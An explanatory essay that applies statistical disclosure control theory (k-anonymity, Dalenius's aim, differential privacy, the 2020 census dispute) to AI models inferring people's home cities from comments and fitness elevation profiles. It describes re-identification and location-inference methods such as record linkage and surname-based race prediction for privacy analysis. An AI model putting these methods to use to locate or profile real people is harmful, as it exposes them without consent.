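# Inferring where people are from what they share: general-purpose AI models and the theory of statistical disclosure control

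## What statistical disclosure control is and what it predicts about shared data

Much of what people share online contains information about where they live, even when it names no place. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pseudonymous comment in a discussion of daily commutes. The writer complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and it is particularly common in Melbourne. When the researchers gave the comment to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model (one trained on broad data and not built for finding locations), it named Melbourne. The comment does not give the writer's name, and some five million people live in Melbourne. Does the comment disclose anything about its writer, and if so, how much?

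Statistical disclosure control (SDC) is the body of methods and theory that statistical agencies have built over more than half a century for releasing data without revealing facts about the individuals in them. It usually deals with a table or a file held by a custodian, the body that decides what to release and applies the protection. A comment, a photo, an elevation profile or a GPS record (a trace, for short) often has no custodian except the person who posts it. The theory still applies, at least if one accepts a principle that *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) calls format neutrality. Under this principle, what matters is what a reader can infer from a release, whether it is a number, a table, a text or a picture.

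### Why statistical agencies needed it

People answer a census more readily if they trust the office that runs it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) recounts that marshals in the early US censuses posted the list of households in the town square. They stopped in 1850 to secure voluntary participation, and Congress passed the first legal protection for individual answers in 1879. The basic safeguard was to publish totals instead of individual entries. Totals for smaller groups protect people less, because a count of one describes a single person, so for the 1970 census the Census Bureau withheld tables that reflected fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that withholding tables did not fully protect people, so in 1990 it began swapping data between similar households in the same area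 instead.

Disclosure is harder to prevent in microdata than in tables. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, define microdata as data sets that contain the values of a number of variables for each respondent. A microdata file has a row for every person, while a table has only counts and sums. Universities and research institutes began to ask for such files as personal computers spread. Deleting the names from a file does not necessarily make it anonymous. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), a study by US government statisticians, considered it virtually certain that many records in a detailed file would have a combination of characteristics unique in the population.

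The same study noted that US laws forbid disclosure absolutely, and that reading them literally would stop or drastically reduce the flow of federal statistics. In practice, agencies accept some risk. Hundepool and colleagues picture the choice of what to release as a map with disclosure risk on one axis and usefulness on the other. Releasing nothing is in one corner, and releasing the original file is in the opposite corner. The custodian sets the highest risk it will tolerate, then looks for the most useful release below that limit. It can withhold and coarsen data or deliberately add error.

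### Dalenius's aim and the kinds of disclosure

An early definition of disclosure, given by Fellegi in 1972, required that a user of the data recognise a particular respondent and then learn something about that respondent. The statistician Tore Dalenius dropped the first condition in 1977. Under his definition, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted, a disclosure has taken place if a release makes it possible to determine some characteristic of a person "more accurately" than one could without it. This definition is very broad. It covers estimates that improve without becoming exact, characteristics that the survey never asked about, and people whom the survey never covered.

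The aim that goes with the definition is that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, expresses this as a comparison of probabilities. Let F be a fact about a person, M the released material, and A the auxiliary information, meaning whatever the person making the inference already knows or can look up. The aim is then

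P(F | M, A) ≈ P(F | A).

The right-hand side is the baseline, what one could have guessed without the data. The further the left-hand side departs from it, the larger the disclosure. For example, if the profile of the hook-turn comment's writer already mentions Australia, the baseline for Melbourne is about one in five, and the comment discloses much less than it would if nothing were known about the writer. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful release can fully meet the aim, then offered differential privacy as a substitute. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology had already warned that demanding zero risk in Dalenius's sense would end a large proportion of releases. The aim is still a good yardstick because applying it requires stating a baseline.

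Disclosures also differ in what the reader of the data learns. Identity disclosure means correctly tying a record to a particular person, and attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a person from the released data. Suppose a fitness company publishes a file of workouts without names. A reader who knows a colleague's exact finishing time in a race might find the one record that contains it, which is identity disclosure, and then see that most of the colleague's other runs begin on the same street, which is attribute disclosure. Attribute disclosure does not require finding the record, however. If every member of the colleague's running club who appears in the file lives in the same suburb, the reader learns the suburb without working out which record is the colleague's.

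Inferential disclosure occurs when a data release lets someone guess a fact about a person more accurately than before. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in the file who run on a certain riverside path live in one district. A reader can now guess more accurately where anyone who uses the path lives, even someone who has never had an account with the company. Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether this should count as disclosure. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, would not count what a release reveals about a person if it would have revealed it just as well without that person's data.

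Watson lists identity, attribute and inferential disclosure, whereas Hundepool and colleagues name only the first two. The difference is smaller than it looks, since their attribute disclosure covers estimated values as well as exact ones. Under Watson's scheme, the hook-turn comment is inferential disclosure. It doesn't link anyone's name to anything, and the guess could be wrong, but the comment makes "Melbourne" a far better guess. This disclosure depends on the writer's own data, so the objection about people outside the file does not apply.

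### Quasi-identifiers

Identity disclosure often starts from quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that do not name a person but help to single one out when combined with others. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate that 87 per cent of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to have a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth. The share fell to 53 per cent when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18 per cent when it was replaced with the county.

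These three attributes mattered because they appeared in two kinds of file. Many US states collected hospital records that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Voter lists had the same attributes along with names and addresses, and Sweeney bought the list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Anyone with both files could attempt linkage, which means matching records about the same person from different sources. The best-known target was William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records were in a file on state employees. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the Cambridge list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

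The figure of 87 per cent may well be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. Golle was not certain what caused the gap, but suspected that it came partly from the coarse age groups in the 1990 census's ZIP code tables. Golle's method also helps explain why the share is so large. Suppose that n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and year of birth, and that birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The chance that nobody else in the group has a given person's birthday is then (364/365)^(n−1). For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 members, for which the formula gives 58 per cent. Coarser data protect people much better. If a file gives the year of birth but not the day and month, only 0.2 per cent of the population is unique.

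A person who is unique in a file can be named only if somebody obtains a second, reasonably complete source that lists the same attributes with names. Sweeney's team later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a collection of DNA data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that the team put names to 241 of these (42 per cent), and that 97 per cent of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames. That 97 per cent is the precision, the share of answers given that are right. Recall, the share of all targets correctly identified, was only about 40 per cent. The two can differ by much more than this, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

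### k-anonymity and the problem of homogeneity

An obvious defence against linkage is to make sure that no record is unique. The rule of k-anonymity requires every released record to match at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers. The custodian can achieve this by coarsening values, such as by grouping ages into ten-year bands, or by deleting them. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, used an invented hospital file to show a weakness in this rule. The following invented file has the same weakness, with a home city in place of a diagnosis.

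| Record | Age | Sex | Sport | Home city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–29 | F | Running | Leeds |
| 2 | 20–29 | F | Running | Brighton |
| 3 | 20–29 | F | Running | Leeds |
| 4 | 20–29 | F | Running | Sheffield |
| 5 | 30–39 | M | Cycling | Bristol |
| 6 | 30–39 | M | Cycling | Bristol |
| 7 | 30–39 | M | Cycling | Bristol |
| 8 | 30–39 | M | Cycling | Bristol |

Age, sex and sport are the quasi-identifiers, and the table is 4-anonymous. Suppose a reader knows someone in the file, a male cyclist aged 34. Four records fit him and the reader can't tell which is his, so there is no identity disclosure. But all four men live in Bristol, so the reader learns that he does too. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack. The problem is older than k-anonymity. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology printed a table of benefit recipients in which all 30 people in one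 county were Black, so anyone who knew that a person received the benefit there also knew that person's race.

All members of a group can share the same sensitive value by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues roughly estimate how often this happens in a file of 60,000 records in groups of five, with a sensitive attribute that takes three values and is uncorrelated with the quasi-identifiers. If the values are equally common, the chance that all five members of a group share one is 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then be uniform, exposing about 740 people. This is probably an underestimate for home city, because where people live is correlated with many other things about them, such as their employer, their sports and their slang.

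In a larger group, it is less likely that all the members share a place by chance, but a larger group does not help when the place is what they have in common. The hook-turn comment is an extreme case. Its writer is hidden among millions of people, a far larger k than any custodian would ask for, but the comment still discloses the city.

The runners in the upper half of the table are somewhat better protected. A reader who looks up a woman of 26 learns only that there is an even chance her city is Leeds. But suppose she has also posted a picture of her usual run before work, along a beach. Leeds and Sheffield are both inland, which leaves Brighton. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a background knowledge attack. Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain a good spread of values for the sensitive attribute, so that a reader needs more outside knowledge to rule out the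 wrong ones.

### How much a city is worth in bits

The size of the crowd in which a person is hidden can also be expressed in bits of information. A primer by the EFF, a US digital rights group, explains that a fact true of a random person with probability p supplies −log₂ p bits, and each bit halves the crowd. Singling out one person among about 8 billion takes log₂ 8,000,000,000, or about 33 bits. A city of 5 million, roughly the size of Melbourne, holds one in 1,600 of those people, so knowing the city supplies log₂ 1,600, or about 10.6 bits. If the inference from the comment is right, it supplies about a third of the bits needed to single out the writer, leaving about 22 to find.

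Sex adds one bit, and a full date of birth adds about 14.8 if births are spread evenly over 80 years. Together with the city, this makes about 26.5 bits, which leaves a crowd of about 86 people. If the location is a neighbourhood of 20,000 residents instead of the city, it provides 18.6 bits by itself, the total rises above 34, and the expected crowd is smaller than one person. The difference between finding a person's city and finding their neighbourhood is therefore larger than it may sound. Sweeney found the same pattern when moving from counties to ZIP codes.

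Bits can be added together only when the facts are independent. In the EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.58 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the birthday. Location clues overlap in the same way, so a piece of Melbourne slang adds little when a hook turn already indicates Melbourne. A total above 33 bits also means only that a complete directory of everyone alive would probably contain a single match, and nobody has such a directory.

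### Risk as the product of two probabilities

A trace may contain enough information to locate someone without anyone ever trying to use it. Elliot, Mackey and Purdam, in *Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios*, start from a formula that Marsh and colleagues proposed in 1991, which in slightly more general terms reads

R = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

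In the original formula, success means identifying a person in a file, but the formula also works if success means finding a home city. Most of the modelling in SDC concerns the second factor. The first depends on motives and opportunities that are hard to estimate, so agencies have tended to set it to 1, as if an attempt were certain. This is the cautious choice for a custodian, since it can only make R too high. It also means that the first factor no longer reflects how much effort or money an attempt takes.

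Elliot and colleagues tried to bring effort back into the analysis by scoring how hard public data sources are to use, based on whether a source is online or only at an office, whether it can be searched as a whole or only one name at a time, and how much access costs. They also saw a good case for letting national agencies ignore what people publish about themselves, partly because it is scattered and covers few people, and partly because people share it voluntarily. The first reason was stronger when somebody had to read the posts by hand.

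Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone tries to find the owner's home city for one account in 10,000, and that 40 per cent of attempts succeed. R is then 0.004 per cent. If attempts come to take so little effort that someone tries for one account in 100, R rises a hundredfold to 0.4 per cent, even though the success rate is still 40 per cent.

### Five predictions

For traces in the hands of general-purpose models, these ideas lead to five predictions, any of which could turn out to be wrong.

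1. Harmless attributes combine to isolate people. A model that picks up a district from one comment, an occupation from another and an approximate age from a third should narrow the field far more than any of the comments would alone. The prediction fails if models recover single attributes well but cannot put them together, or if the attributes overlap so much that the crowd stays large.

2. Hiding identity does not hide a shared attribute. Deleting names and account details should do little to stop a model from finding a home city, as long as the remaining content is typical of people who live there.

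3. Protection depends on auxiliary information that nobody can bound. The hook-turn comment is safe with a reader who has never heard of hook turns, and a general-purpose model has read about a great many local customs. Abowd and Hawes point to the huge databases of individual records that companies and government bodies now hold, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that rules on anonymity should assume as little as possible about who will use a release and how. If they are right, a trace that was safe when its owner posted it can become unsafe later without any change to the trace.

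4. Repeated releases add up. Every new use of the same data leaks something, in the view of Cohen and colleagues, so a custodian has to control the total as well as each release. Someone who posts fifty workouts should therefore be easier to locate than someone who posts one, even if each workout would pass inspection by itself. The gain from each further trace should shrink once the traces begin to repeat one another.

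5. Cheaper attempts raise risk even when accuracy does not improve. Staab and colleagues argue that the main change lies here: an intruder with an off-the-shelf model no longer has to pay human profilers, or to collect data and train a special system, and can work through many more accounts. A comparison of accuracy alone, between a model and a skilled human investigator, would miss this entirely.

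## The census dispute over whether an accurate guess is a disclosure

In the spring of 2021, political scientists and computer scientists argued publicly, over the US census, about whether an improved guess about a person is a disclosure. On 28 April, the Census Bureau released a demonstration of the system that would protect the 2020 results and gave the public a month to comment. The Bureau had run the system on the 2010 answers, so outsiders could compare its output with the published figures. The new system added random error to the counts under a rule called differential privacy, instead of swapping similar households.

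The Bureau made the change after trying to reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. *Equitable differential privacy* reports that in 2018 Bureau staff, working from the 2010 figures, got sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block (the smallest area in the tables) all exactly right for 46 per cent of the population, or 71 per cent if age could be off by one year.

### Predicting race from a surname and an address

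Race is perhaps the most sensitive item in the census. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, mainly studied what the added error would do to the drawing of electoral districts, but they also tested whether it made a person's race harder to guess. They used a method that expert witnesses in voting rights cases rely on, because most states' voter lists do not record race. It starts from the racial make-up of the place where a voter lives, which comes from the census, and adjusts it for how common the voter's surname is in each racial group. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a voter with surname n in place g belongs to group r is

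P(r | n, g) = P(n | r) P(r | g) / Σ P(n | r′) P(r′ | g),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

In an invented example, 2 in 10,000 White people and 8 in 10,000 Black people have a certain surname, and a block is 70 per cent White and 30 per cent Black. Per 10,000 residents of such a block, we would expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 White people and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 Black people with the surname. The probability that a voter there with this surname is Black is therefore 2.4/3.8, or 63 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a voter whose name we do not know. On a block that is 95 per cent White and 5 per cent Black, the probability for a voter with the same surname falls to 17 per cent.

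North Carolina's voter list includes the race that voters report, so researchers can check the guesses against it. Kenny and colleagues assigned each of about 5.8 million voters to the most probable group. They guessed wrong for 15.1 per cent of voters with both the 2010 census as originally published and the demonstration data, and for 15.6 per cent with a noisier version. Adding first and middle names reduced the error to about 10 per cent in all three cases.

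In a draft dated 28 May, *Impact of the Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), the same researchers treated this as a failure of protection. They had expected accuracy to fall dramatically because they thought the system was supposed to protect people from exactly this type of analysis. They advised the Bureau to go back to swapping.

### The rejoinder

Ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography, including Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, answered on 3 June in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They imagine a 40-year-old smoker, Mr S. Before he was born, researchers had established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who is told that he smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. They argue that this inference does not violate his privacy, and that to hold otherwise "is to define science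 to be a privacy attack".

They argue that the surname method works the same way. A voter's name and address correspond to Mr S's smoking, and her race corresponds to his cancer risk. The census supplies only the relationship between names, addresses and race across a population. A voter who changes her name or moves across the country gets a different prediction, as in the example above, even though her race has not changed and her own census answer would still apply to her.

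On this view, the equal error rates are good news. Differential privacy is designed to let people learn patterns in a population while hiding what any one respondent contributed, and the test showed that it had preserved the patterns. Bun and colleagues thought the older system was the dangerous one, describing it as roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

The dates of the data support their reading of the test. The racial make-up of the blocks came from 2010, and the voter list from 2021. Anyone who moved to a block between those years was not in its 2010 counts, so the geographic part of the guess about that person was based entirely on other people's answers.

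Kenny and colleagues softened their conclusions in August 2021, and later conceded that some of the draft's language had been too strong. They also agreed that accurate guesses do not violate differential privacy. But in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), they argued that the public may care instead about how well a stranger can guess a person's race once the census is out. With surnames alone, 40.9 per cent of their guesses were wrong, and adding the final version of the protected data reduced the error to 15.5 per cent. They also quoted a report that the Bureau had commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to that report, the risk that matters is that the release lets someone infer a person's characteristics more accurately than they could without it.

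The figure of 40.9 per cent exaggerates how much the census adds. About 70 per cent of the voters in the test were White, so someone who ignored the surnames and guessed "White" every time would have been wrong only about 30 per cent of the time. Compared with that error rate, using surnames and census data together roughly halves the error. This is still a large gain, which Bun and colleagues do not deny. The two sides mostly disagree about what the guess should be compared with.

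### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's aim

JASON's criterion is close to Dalenius's aim. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) use an example about height to explain why that aim is impossible to meet. Suppose that people regard their exact height as a secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, that person can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. They could not have learned this from the remark alone, so by Dalenius's standard the release has disclosed her height, whether or not her own height is in the database.

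The proof generalises this example. A release is useful only if readers learn something from it that they could not have predicted. Anyone who knows the data in advance can use this unpredictable part as a key to encrypt a secret about a person, then hand out the encrypted secret as a hint. Suppose the secret is the digit 7 and a forthcoming statistic ends in 5. The hint is 2, the last digit of their sum. By itself it looks like a random digit, but a reader who has the statistic can work out that 7 is the only digit that gives a sum ending in 2 when added to 5. With a longer secret, a reader who has both the hint and the release almost always recovers it, while a reader who has only the hint almost never does. Adding noise to the release does not prevent this if the release remains accurate enough to be useful.

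Dwork and Naor grant that an adversary with such a hint is arguably contrived, but they conclude that nobody can discuss preventing disclosure without also discussing what readers already know. For the comment about waiting for a hook turn, the common knowledge that hook turns are typical of Melbourne is enough, so nobody needs to construct a hint.

### Differential privacy

If a release can expose people who are not in the data, staying out of the data can't fully protect anyone. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, therefore proposed a weaker promise: taking part should make little difference to what happens to a person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the partly random procedure that turns a dataset into a release. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

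P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a common variant that adds a small quantity δ to the right-hand side to allow some flexibility.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) illustrate the idea in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* with a 52-year-old woman called Jessie. The data contain 523 women of her age, or 522 if the custodian replaces her record with that of a 60-year-old man. A reader who knows everyone else's answers could learn her age and sex from the exact count. If the custodian adds random error, the published count could be 523 in either case, and the inequality limits how much more likely that is when her record is included. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1.

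The Bureau chose ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, which allows a factor of about 328 million. This is an upper limit, and what anyone can learn may be far less. Kenny and colleagues point out that JASON nevertheless concluded that the formal guarantee at this level provides little assured uncertainty. So one can accept the rejoinder's whole argument and still doubt that the formal guarantee for 2020 meant much.

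### Three baselines

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) uses a medical analogy to compare three ways of measuring disclosure. The first sets an absolute limit on certainty, which is like asking how likely a patient is to die within some number of months. The second compares certainty before and after the release, which is like asking how that probability changes after a treatment. The third compares releases with and without the person's own record, which is like comparing mortality between treated patients and a control group.

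Dalenius's aim depends on comparing what a reader could guess about a person before and after a release. Kifer and colleagues object that this treats everything people learn from a release as a violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. Jarmin and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the custodian assumes that the reader already knew the general pattern, so that only the use of the person's record can change the guess. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, also prove that guarantees of this kind are possible despite Dwork and Naor's result. Their guarantees hide what is peculiar to one dataset but let readers learn what would be true of almost any dataset drawn from the same population.

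Differential privacy is based on comparing what can be inferred about a person with and without their own record. Kifer and colleagues count an unwanted inference as a breach only if including that person's information caused it. *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (Hawes, Brassell and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same test for statistical agencies. In the 2020 census, 90 per cent of Maine's population was non-Hispanic White, so anyone can guess a random resident's ethnicity with 90 per cent confidence. Hawes and colleagues do not count this as disclosure, because the guess does not depend on the resident's own answers. When a guess does depend on those answers, the agency still has to decide how much certainty is too much, and Hawes and colleagues think this question typically has no objective answer.

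This baseline can miss what other people's records reveal about a person. Saeidian and colleagues give the example of a patient, Bob, whose medical data are perfectly correlated with those of many other patients. Removing Bob's record then removes little of the information about him. A strict defender of the baseline would say this is correct because Bob's participation did not cause the inference, but Bob may still worry about what others can infer.

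The third baseline is an absolute limit on how sure anyone may become, whatever they knew before. Kenny and colleagues trace it to work by the statisticians Duncan and Lambert in the 1980s. It measures what people may ultimately care about, but it is awkward as a rule for releases. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of Montana, which was 89 per cent White in 2010. Under a limit of, say, 85 per cent, the Bureau could not publish even that figure. A neighbour who already knows someone's race would also be over the limit, even if the release contained no information.

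Jarmin and colleagues score these approaches against a list of requirements and find that the comparison with and without the record meets the most, and the absolute limit the fewest. Their objections to the absolute limit are strong, but their scores are weak evidence in this dispute. Most of the researchers worked for the Census Bureau and were defending a method it had already adopted. They also required that generalisable inference not count as a violation, which is the point Kenny's and Bun's groups disagreed about.

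### The hook-turn comment under each baseline

Suppose again that the comment writer's profile mentions Australia, so the probability of Melbourne is about 20 per cent before anyone reads the comment. Suppose also that a commuter in Melbourne is 50 times as likely (an invented figure) to complain about waiting for a hook turn as a commuter elsewhere in Australia. By Bayes' rule, as with surnames, the comment raises the odds on Melbourne from 1:4 to 50:4 and the probability to 93 per cent.

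This is a large disclosure compared with what the reader knew before. The objection that this comparison would make science a privacy attack does not apply here. Even if the reader has known about hook turns for years, the probability without the comment is still 20 per cent, so all of the increase comes from reading the comment.

The comparison with and without the writer's record depends on whether the data are the model's training text or the comment itself. If the developer of a general-purpose model had removed everything this writer ever posted from the training text, the model would almost certainly still connect hook turns with Melbourne, because so many other people have written about them. Bun and colleagues' reply therefore applies to the model's general knowledge, which does not violate the writer's privacy. But if the data are the comment itself, removing the writer's record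 removes the whole release, and the probability returns to 20 per cent. For a single comment, the baseline that Kifer and colleagues prefer therefore gives the same result as the one they reject.

In North Carolina, the census added a general pattern to voters' names and addresses, which were already available from the voter list. The comment instead adds a fact about a person to a general pattern that is already available. Bun and colleagues' example begins after the reader has been told that Mr S smokes, so their argument shows that drawing the conclusion about cancer is not a violation, but not that revealing his smoking was harmless. Their reply likewise covers the step from "hook turn" to "Melbourne", but not the earlier step, in which the reader learns that this particular person waits for hook turns.

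Even the step that the reply covers has to rest on general knowledge. Jarmin and colleagues describe a release showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in a ZIP code have cancer, and they count this as a breach of confidentiality because the group is so small. Local knowledge can be just as narrow. Suppose a model connects a bakery's nickname with one street because it has seen a handful of posts about the bakery, some of them by the writer. The knowledge would then not come only from other people, and removing the writer's posts might weaken the connection.

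The clue can also come from somebody else. If a friend writes that she and the commenter wait at the same hook turn every morning, her post exposes the commenter's city even if the commenter has never posted anything. Comparing what can be inferred with and without the commenter's own record finds no disclosure here, but comparing what can be inferred before and after the friend's post does. People constantly mention each other on social media, so this is a substantial gap in the first comparison.

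An absolute limit of 90 per cent would flag the original comment, since 93 per cent is above it. It would also flag a remark about lunch if the author's profile already named their city. But it would pass a clue that raised the probability of some small town from 1 in 10,000 to 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase. The final probability matters to someone deciding whether to act on a guess, for example by travelling to the town, but it is a poor measure of how much any one post contributed.

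Differential privacy, the Bureau's remedy, does not transfer well to a comment, whichever baseline one prefers. It works for a census because one person's answer barely changes a count of thousands. Applied to a single comment, it would require the published text to be almost as likely whatever the writer had wanted to say. With ε = 1, the probability that the writer is in Melbourne could rise from 20 per cent to at most about 40 per cent, but readers would also learn very little about the writer's commute.

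Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, from confidentiality, a third party's ability to prevent disclosure of the information it has collected. The Bureau owes its respondents confidentiality by law. The comment's writer chose to publish the clue, so a correct guess does not breach confidentiality in that sense. It can still reduce the writer's privacy, particularly if the writer meant to complain about an intersection and did not realise that the complaint identified a city.

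## Workout records with the map hidden: elevation profiles and concealed start points

A runner who posts a workout on a fitness app such as Strava usually shares a map of the route, the distance, the time and an elevation profile, which is a graph of the height of the ground along the route. Unlike the comment about the hook turn, this record has a custodian, the company behind the app, which decides what other users can see and how the privacy settings work. The questions that statistical agencies ask about a release therefore apply almost unchanged.

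*Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks* (Hassan, Hussain and Bates, 2018) compared the settings of eight popular apps. Most let users make a whole profile or a single workout private. Three (Strava, Garmin Connect and Map My Tracks) also let users place a privacy zone around a home or workplace. If a workout began or ended inside the zone, other users saw only the part of the route outside it. Private workouts did not count towards challenges or the leaderboards on which users compare their times.

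A user might also want to hide the map altogether but keep the elevation profile, to show how hard the route was. In *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide*, Meteriz, Yıldıran and Mohaisen (2020) say that Strava and Runkeeper already allowed this. *Understanding the Potential Risks of Sharing Elevation Information on Fitness Applications*, a second version of the work by Meteriz, Yıldıran and colleagues, treats it more as something users were asking for. They also asked 60 people who regularly exercise outdoors whether hiding the map and sharing only statistics such as speed and elevation changes was enough to protect their privacy. Twenty-five said yes, 18 said maybe and 17 said no.

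### Guessing a place from the height of the ground

The researchers tested this belief under three assumptions about what an attacker knows. In the known-history test, the attacker has records of the target's earlier workouts, perhaps as a former contact the target has blocked, and tries to work out where a new one took place. In the known-city test, the attacker knows which city the target lives in and tries to find the right part of it. In the test with no prior knowledge, the attacker has only the elevation profile and tries to find the city.

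Each test had its own dataset. The known-history test used 736 workouts from four areas: 366 from Washington, 232 from Orlando, 120 from New York and 18 from San Diego. Meteriz and colleagues first said these workouts came from Strava users in general, but later reported the same counts as coming from one volunteer athlete. The known-city test covered 22 areas in six cities, with New Jersey counted as a city and Baltimore as part of Washington. The test with no prior knowledge used 6,920 profiles from ten US cities.

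The city and borough data come from popular stretches of road and trail, which Strava users mark out to compare times, not from anybody's workouts. The researchers looked up the heights along these stretches in Google's map data, so the heights lack the errors a sports watch would introduce. The stretches are also not complete runs like the ones people post, which often begin at the front door. The results may therefore not carry over to real posts.

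The researchers then converted the height curves into forms that existing classifiers could handle. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. For one set of tests, the researchers turned each curve into text. They gave every distinct height a short code, so that a climb from 12 to 14 metres might become the "words" ab, ac, ad, and counted how often each word and each short sequence of words occurred. For another, they drew each curve as a small line graph, with the line coloured by height, and gave the pictures to a neural network of a type common in image recognition.

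Both methods preserve absolute height as well as the shape of the curve, so two hills of identical shape, one near sea level and the other at 1,800 metres, have no words in common and are drawn in different colours. This probably made some of the ten cities easy to tell apart, because Colorado Springs lies at about 1,800 metres while Miami and Tampa are almost at sea level.

In most tests, the researchers split the profiles into ten parts, trained a classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been tested. The published accuracy was 93.9 per cent for ten cities. For areas within a city, the best accuracies ranged from 68 per cent in Los Angeles to 87 per cent in Miami. In the known-history test, the best result was 98.5 per cent with two or three regions and 95.8 per cent with all four.

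The known-history figures are high partly because people repeat their routes. The researchers drew a rectangle around each route and found that rectangles in the same region overlapped by 35 per cent on average. A workout in the test set could therefore be a near copy of one in the training set. This is realistic for an attacker who has somebody's old workouts, but it makes the figures weak evidence of how well the method would place an unfamiliar route. The predictions are also coarse, distinguishing only places such as Washington and Orlando. None of the experiments recovers a route, although Meteriz and colleagues write in their abstract that an attacker could predict "even a route".

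### What an accuracy of 93.9 per cent means

In the ten-city test, the classifier with 93.9 per cent accuracy had a recall of only 70.2 per cent. The test used the same number of profiles from every city, so these figures should be equal, because average recall and accuracy in the ordinary sense are then both the share of profiles that the classifier places in the right city.

They fit together if the published accuracy also gives credit for correct answers of the form "not this city". Suppose that a profile comes from Tampa, and that we score the classifier separately on each of the ten cities. If it answers Tampa, it gets all ten right. If it answers Miami, it is wrong about Tampa and wrong about Miami, but it has correctly ruled out the other eight cities and scores 80 per cent. With C equally common places and a share r of profiles placed correctly, the average score is

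accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − r)/C.

For r = 0.702 and C = 10, this gives 94.0 per cent, against the published 93.9. Meteriz and colleagues do not give this formula, which is reconstructed from their published figures, but it reproduces all 15 of their accuracy figures for text-encoded city data to within 0.8 percentage points. It also explains why their best accuracy rises from 81 per cent with three cities to 94 per cent with ten, although choosing among more cities ought to be harder and recall hardly changes, at about 70 per cent.

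With ten cities, a classifier that was wrong every time would still score 80 per cent on this measure, and one that guessed at random would score 82 per cent. The table below compares some of the published figures with random guessing. The image results come from networks that the researchers fine-tuned, or retrained, in several rounds to cope with unequal amounts of data.

| Test | Places | Published accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing | Published recall | Recall of random guessing |
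|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, text | 3 | 80.9% | 55.6% | 71.2% | 33.3% |
| Cities, text | 10 | 93.9% | 82.0% | 70.2% | 10.0% |
| Cities, image | 10 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 45.3% | 10.0% |
| Parts of San Francisco, image | 4 | 65.4% | 62.5% | 30.7% | 25.0% |
| Parts of Los Angeles, image | 4 | 63.6% | 62.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Parts of New York, image | 6 | 72.8% | 72.2% | 18.1% | 16.7% |

The ten-city result holds up fairly well after this correction. Placing 70 per cent of profiles in the correct city is seven times better than chance, so the profiles clearly contain information about the city. The New York image model did barely better than random guessing, even though its accuracy was 72.8 per cent.

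The reconstruction is less certain for some of the other boroughs. It misses the published figures for Washington and New Jersey by two or three points, and it fits Miami only if there were four candidate areas rather than the three the researchers list. For New York, another way of training the image network did better than fine-tuning. It reached 79.4 per cent, which, if the same formula applies, would mean placing about 38 per cent of profiles correctly, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

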